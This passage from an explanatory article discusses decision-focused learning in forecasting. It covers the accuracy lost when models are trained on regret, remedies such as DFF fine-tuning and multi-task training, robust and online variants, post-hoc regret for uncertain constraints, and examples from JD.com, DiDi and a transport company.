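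Errors are easier to find when staff can compare a forecast with what happened. If a direct network orders 500 umbrellas and 400 remain unsold, staff can't tell from the order alone whether the network overestimated rainfall or misjudged the cost of a shortage. A decision-focused model gives them a forecast to check, although training on decisions can make its numbers harder to interpret. JD.com partly addresses this by training its allocation model on forecast error as well as operating costs.

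The two approaches also respond differently to new costs and rules. If storage becomes twice as expensive, a planner using an optimiser can change one number and get new orders the same day, even if the forecaster would benefit from retraining. JD.com's first network learned from orders calculated at the old costs, so the company would have to recalculate those orders and retrain the network. Amazon's network takes prices and purchase costs as inputs, so it can adjust to changes similar to those in its training data. A new rule, such as a minimum order size, would still require changing the simulator and retraining.

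JD.com's newest model had this kind of trouble with promotions, because the policy it had learned for ordinary weeks was too cautious for a major sale. Zhao and colleagues trained it further on a small set of decisions by human experts, and its cost advantage over the live system during the promotion rose from 9.9% to 11.2%. The main training takes at most eight hours on one graphics processor, so retraining is practical, but experts first have to supply example decisions.

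## What is lost when a forecast is trained for one decision?

A decision-focused forecaster can become inaccurate wherever accuracy didn't affect the decision it was trained on. Its forecasts can then mislead planners, and they can be worse than accurate forecasts for any other decision, including the same decision under new rules. Training can also go wrong when records are few, when costs change over time, or when the unknowns appear in the constraints. Several remedies bring back some of the accuracy training that decision-focused learning replaced.

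### Forecasts that are no longer in minutes

Suppose a forecaster predicts the times of both roads, and on the wet Monday it outputs (300, 400) minutes when the true times are (30, 40). Regret doesn't depend on the forecast's scale, so it is still zero. SPO+ is zero too, so training on either loss wouldn't correct a forecast of five hours for a half-hour trip.

This is harmless if only the optimiser uses the numbers, but often people use them too. Hu and colleagues, whose theorems favour least squares, point out that quantitative tools often support a human decision maker, and that the two-stage method gives her a prediction she can judge and use as she sees fit. A planner who sees a forecast of 400 minutes for a trip across town can't tell whether something is broken, and she can't use the figure to promise a customer an arrival time.

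In *DFF*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of accuracy by training the same neural network both ways on a simulated network-flow problem. SPO+ cut regret from 5.06% to 4.63% but raised the mean squared error from 0.34 to 1.92.

A similar problem appeared in data from the ride-hailing company DiDi Chuxing, which uses a forecast "subsidy conversion rate" to divide a subsidy budget between cities. The true rates fall into two clusters, but a network trained with SPO+ predicted only one. Its allocations were good, but an analyst studying its forecasts would have seen no sign of the two clusters.

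### Keeping the forecasts close to the truth

One remedy is to train on a mixture:

loss = decision loss + λ × squared error

The forecasts (30, 40) and (300, 400) both have zero regret on the wet Monday, but the second has a squared error of 202,500. Even weighted by λ = 0.0001, this error adds about 20 to its loss, so the first would have the lower loss in training. A forecast of (30, 26) has a loss of about 10, nearly all of it regret, so among plausible forecasts the loss still depends mostly on the decision. The user has to find a suitable λ by trial and error, and no value guarantees that a particular forecast will stay reasonable.

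Yang and colleagues set a hard limit instead. Their method, decision-focused fine-tuning (DFF), leaves an existing forecaster unchanged and trains a small network to adjust its output:

adjusted forecast = forecast × (1 − ε + 2ε × s)

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the features, so no forecast can move by more than a fraction ε. If the existing forecast for the town road is 26 minutes, ε = 0.2 allows anything from 20.8 to 31.2, which is enough to exceed the ring road's 30 minutes and change the driver's choice. With ε = 0.1, the forecast can't rise above 28.6, so the driver still wrongly takes the town road.

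Yang and colleagues prove that the root mean squared error can rise by at most ε times the root mean square of the original forecasts, so a larger ε gives a weaker guarantee. In their simulated tests they set ε to 0.5, which lets the network raise or lower a forecast by up to half.

DFF doesn't need a gradient through the original forecaster, so it works with models that other decision-focused methods can't easily train. DiDi has two such models, a simulator of the ride-hailing market and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The two experiments below measure error on different scales, so errors can be compared only within each experiment.

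| Experiment | Forecaster | Regret | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | XGBoost alone | 2.54% | 0.45 |
| XGBoost | Neural network with SPO+ | 2.40% | 2.04 |
| XGBoost | XGBoost with DFF | 2.39% | 0.49 |
| Simulator | Simulator alone | 2.79% | 0.0259 |
| Simulator | Simulator with DFF | 2.11% | 0.0261 |

DFF had about the same regret as SPO+ with a quarter of the error. It helped the simulator more than it helped XGBoost, cutting the simulator's regret by about a quarter. That regret stopped falling once ε passed 0.2, while the error kept rising, so modest adjustments gave most of the benefit.

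DFF's results on the simulated benchmarks are less impressive. It lowered regret in all four, but never by more than 0.11 percentage points. On one of them, a plain tree model had a regret of 5.26%. Training it for accuracy with two-fold cross-validation cut this to 4.49%, and DFF then cut it to 4.39%, so most of the improvement came from better accuracy training.

### A closed road and a second user

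On the wet Monday, the town road takes 40 minutes. Suppose a decision-focused forecaster predicts 70 and an accuracy-trained one predicts 38. Both send the driver to the ring road. Then the ring road closes for repairs, and the only alternative to the town road is a country lane that always takes 50 minutes. A colleague who has to drive through town also uses the forecast to decide when to leave for a nine o'clock meeting.

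| Use of the forecast | Forecast of 70 | Forecast of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Ring road or town road | Ring road, no regret | Ring road, no regret |
| Country lane or town road | Lane, ten minutes lost | Town road, no regret |
| When to leave for the meeting | 7:50, arrives 30 minutes early | 8:22, arrives two minutes late |

While the ring road was open, forecasts of 40 and 70 led to the same regret, so training on regret didn't favour either. Retraining with the lane in the optimiser would correct the driver's choice, which only requires a forecast below 50. It might not help the colleague, who needs the time itself.

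An accurate forecast is safer to share because the ceiling on regret described earlier, forecast error times the diameter of the allowed region, holds for any set of allowed decisions. A small error therefore gives some protection even for decisions nobody had planned when the model was trained, whereas low regret on one decision does not limit regret on another.

### Training for several decisions at once

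A team that knows which decisions a forecast will be used for can train the model for all of them together. Tang and Khalil (2022), in *Multi-Task Predict-then-Optimize*, give two designs. If every decision uses the same costs, as when several drivers share a road map, the model makes one forecast and is trained on the sum of the decision losses. If each decision has its own costs, the decisions share the network's early layers but have separate final layers. They also use GradNorm, a method that adjusts the weight of each loss during training so that no task dominates.

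They tested the first design on a simulated map with 30 places. Some tasks were shortest paths, and others were round trips through 15 to 22 of the places. The costs depended nonlinearly on the features, but the forecaster had only one layer, so it was misspecified. With 100 training examples, the best overall results came from a shared forecaster trained with GradNorm on the decision losses plus squared error. Training for accuracy gave lower forecast error but much higher regret.

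Adding squared error to the training loss consistently improved the decision-focused models trained with SPO+. So with little data, keeping forecasts realistic may improve decisions as well as forecast accuracy. Tang and Khalil also trained a separate model for each task, which produced different travel times for the same road, so two departments using those models would be working from conflicting forecasts.

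The advantage over separate models disappeared with 1,000 examples. Separate models also caught up as the data grew in another test, which used Warcraft maps where humans, nagas and dwarves face different terrain costs. Someone must also list the tasks before training, so a forecaster trained on every current route would still not be specifically prepared for a closed ring road.

### Few records and noisy ones

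In *Data Driven VRP*, Mandi, Canoy and colleagues (2021) worked with a small transport company whose planners used commercial routing software but reworked most of its output. They trained a network to predict where the planners would send a van after each stop, then used a solver to find the most likely set of routes. Each day of deliveries gave one training example. Because the company didn't make deliveries every day, collecting 180 examples would take more than six months, and some customers ordered only once or twice a month.

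The researchers kept the network small to avoid overfitting. With so little data, a decision-focused loss had no advantage over a standard classification loss.

Observed regret is unreliable when records are few. The town road takes 20 or 45 minutes with equal probability, so the ring road, at 30 minutes, is the better choice on average. In a sample of four days, there is a 31% chance that at least three are quick, which would make the town road look better. With 100 days, the chance of this mistake is about 2%. A two-stage forecaster that averaged the same four days would be misled too. But if the model is right, training on squared error can also use data from other kinds of day, as it did for the trader.

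Schutte, Postek and Yorke-Smith (2024), in *Robust Losses for Decision-Focused Learning*, propose three losses that approximate expected regret more robustly than regret on the training records does. They trained two leading decision-focused methods with these losses and report that regret on new data generally fell, with no extra computing time per pass.

Overfitting is easy to see in a toy problem from *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization*, where the forecaster has to learn to avoid one corner of the allowed region. In some runs, the standard model stopped choosing that corner on the training examples but kept choosing it on some validation examples. Regularising the predicted costs lowered regret on both types of problem tested.

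The features can be wrong as well. Caunhye and colleagues cite regional weather data that don't match conditions at a wind turbine, income statistics that are outdated when a disaster strikes, and patients' inaccurate reports of whether they took their medicine. Their version of SPO+ trains against the worst errors in the features within a set limit. On a network-flow problem, it gave better decisions and more stable training than ordinary SPO+.

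Some planners worry more about rare disasters than about average regret. Suppose one forecaster adds one minute to the driver's route every day, and another adds nothing on nine days and ten minutes on the tenth. Their average regret is the same, but over the worst tenth of days it is one minute for the first and ten for the second. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) trains on this average over the worst cases, called conditional value at risk (CVaR). The model still outputs a single forecast, so each new decision needs only the ordinary optimiser. But the worst tenth of 180 delivery days is only 18 records, so a small company would have even less data to learn from.

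### When costs change over time

The theory described earlier assumes records from an unchanging source. However, DiDi can use only about three months of market history for its subsidy forecasts.

Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues (2025), in *Online Decision-Focused Learning*, study a forecaster that keeps learning while in use. Each day goes as follows:

1. The forecaster receives the day's features and predicts the costs.
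2. The optimiser chooses a decision.
3. The true costs of all the options become known.
4. The program updates the forecaster for the next day.

The link between features and costs may change from day to day, and the model doesn't have to be well-specified. The main restriction is that near ties between plans must be rare. Capitaine and colleagues give two ways to carry out step 4, both using a smoothed optimiser. One refits the forecaster to all past days, with random noise added to the objective. The other takes a single step based on the latest day.

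The guarantees compare the forecaster's decisions with those made using the best parameters in its model family, an easier standard than the best decision in hindsight. For the refitting method, the benchmark is the best single set of parameters for the whole period. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the average extra cost over T days falls as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many days.

The single-step method competes with a harder benchmark, which may use different parameters every day. Its bound is proportional to

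((1 + P) / T)^(1/4)

where P is the total distance that the near-best parameters move over the period. If they move less and less, the bound shrinks. If they move by the same amount every day, P grows in proportion to T and the bound stops improving. Both guarantees also include an error term for how far training falls short of the best parameters, which may be large because the loss isn't convex.

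A simulation with 5,000 rounds used a linear forecaster to pick the cheapest of several items whose costs were highly nonlinear. Both methods led to lower costs than online versions of least squares and SPO+, despite larger forecast errors. But the simulation redrew the true parameters at random around a fixed centre each round, so it tested noise and misspecification more than lasting change, such as traffic that grows every year. Step 3 also needs the costs of the options not taken, which are often missing in practice.

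### Plans that turn out to be impossible

So far the constraints have been known. Suppose instead that a firm must book van space before it knows the load, which is equally likely to be 50 or 150 units. Space costs 1 per unit, and the firm must book enough for the forecast load. If it books too little, a courier takes the rest at 3 per unit.

Ordinary regret breaks down here. If the firm books 50 units and the load is 150, the booking costs 100 less than the best workable plan, so regret is −100. Training on this number would reward forecasts that are too low. *Post-hoc regret* fixes this by including the cost of repairing the plan:

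post-hoc regret = cost after repair, with any penalty − cost of the best plan in hindsight

Zheng and colleagues use a definition of this kind, in which the repair rule leaves any workable plan unchanged. Post-hoc regret can't be negative, because a repaired plan is always workable.

| Space booked | Total cost if the load is 50 | Total cost if the load is 150 | Average cost | Average post-hoc regret |
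|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 350 | 200 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 250 | 175 | 75 |
| 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 50 |

The average load is 100, but booking 100 units of van space costs more than booking 150. Although the cost of van space is linear, booking the conditional mean fails because a shortage costs more to fix than a surplus. This is a form of the newsvendor problem, which Liu notes can be written either with a cost whose slope changes at the level of demand or with an unknown limit in the constraints.

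Early methods could only approximate post-hoc regret, and only for linear packing and covering problems, such as fitting goods into a limited space or buying enough to meet a need. *Branch & Learn with Post-hoc Correction for Predict+Optimize* (Hu and Lee, 2023) shows how to compute it exactly for problems that a suitable recursive algorithm can solve. The paper also compares several combinations of repair rules and penalties, because the right combination depends on the application.

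That choice can change the forecast. If the courier charges 1.5 per unit instead of 3, the average costs of booking 50, 100 and 150 units become 125, 137.5 and 150. Training would then move the forecast from 150 to 50, even though the loads haven't changed, so a forecaster trained under one courier contract could be badly wrong under the next.

### What the teams have to share

In a two-stage system, the planning team can sign a new courier contract without telling the forecasting team. With decision-focused training, the optimiser runs inside the training loop, so the forecasting team needs the planners' code, costs and repair rules. When any of these changes, the teams should at least retest the forecaster before release, and may have to retrain it.

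DiDi's case shows why a company may not want to rebuild its forecasting system for decision-focused learning. Yang and colleagues, some of whom work at DiDi, say it uses XGBoost because it is accurate enough, robust and easy to implement. XGBoost needs second derivatives of the loss, which existing decision-focused methods didn't provide. Yang and colleagues also call it unrealistic to replace simulators that have proved reliable in many cases. DFF let them keep both systems and add a correction on top, although the correction still has to be trained with the optimiser.

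Agreeing on an objective can be harder than sharing code. At the transport company, the routing software minimised distance and travel time, but the planners were rarely satisfied with its routes. Drivers also cared about familiar neighbourhoods, the state of the roads and good places to stop for lunch. Mandi, Canoy and colleagues considered it nearly impossible to write all these preferences down, so they inferred the preferences from the planners' past routes.
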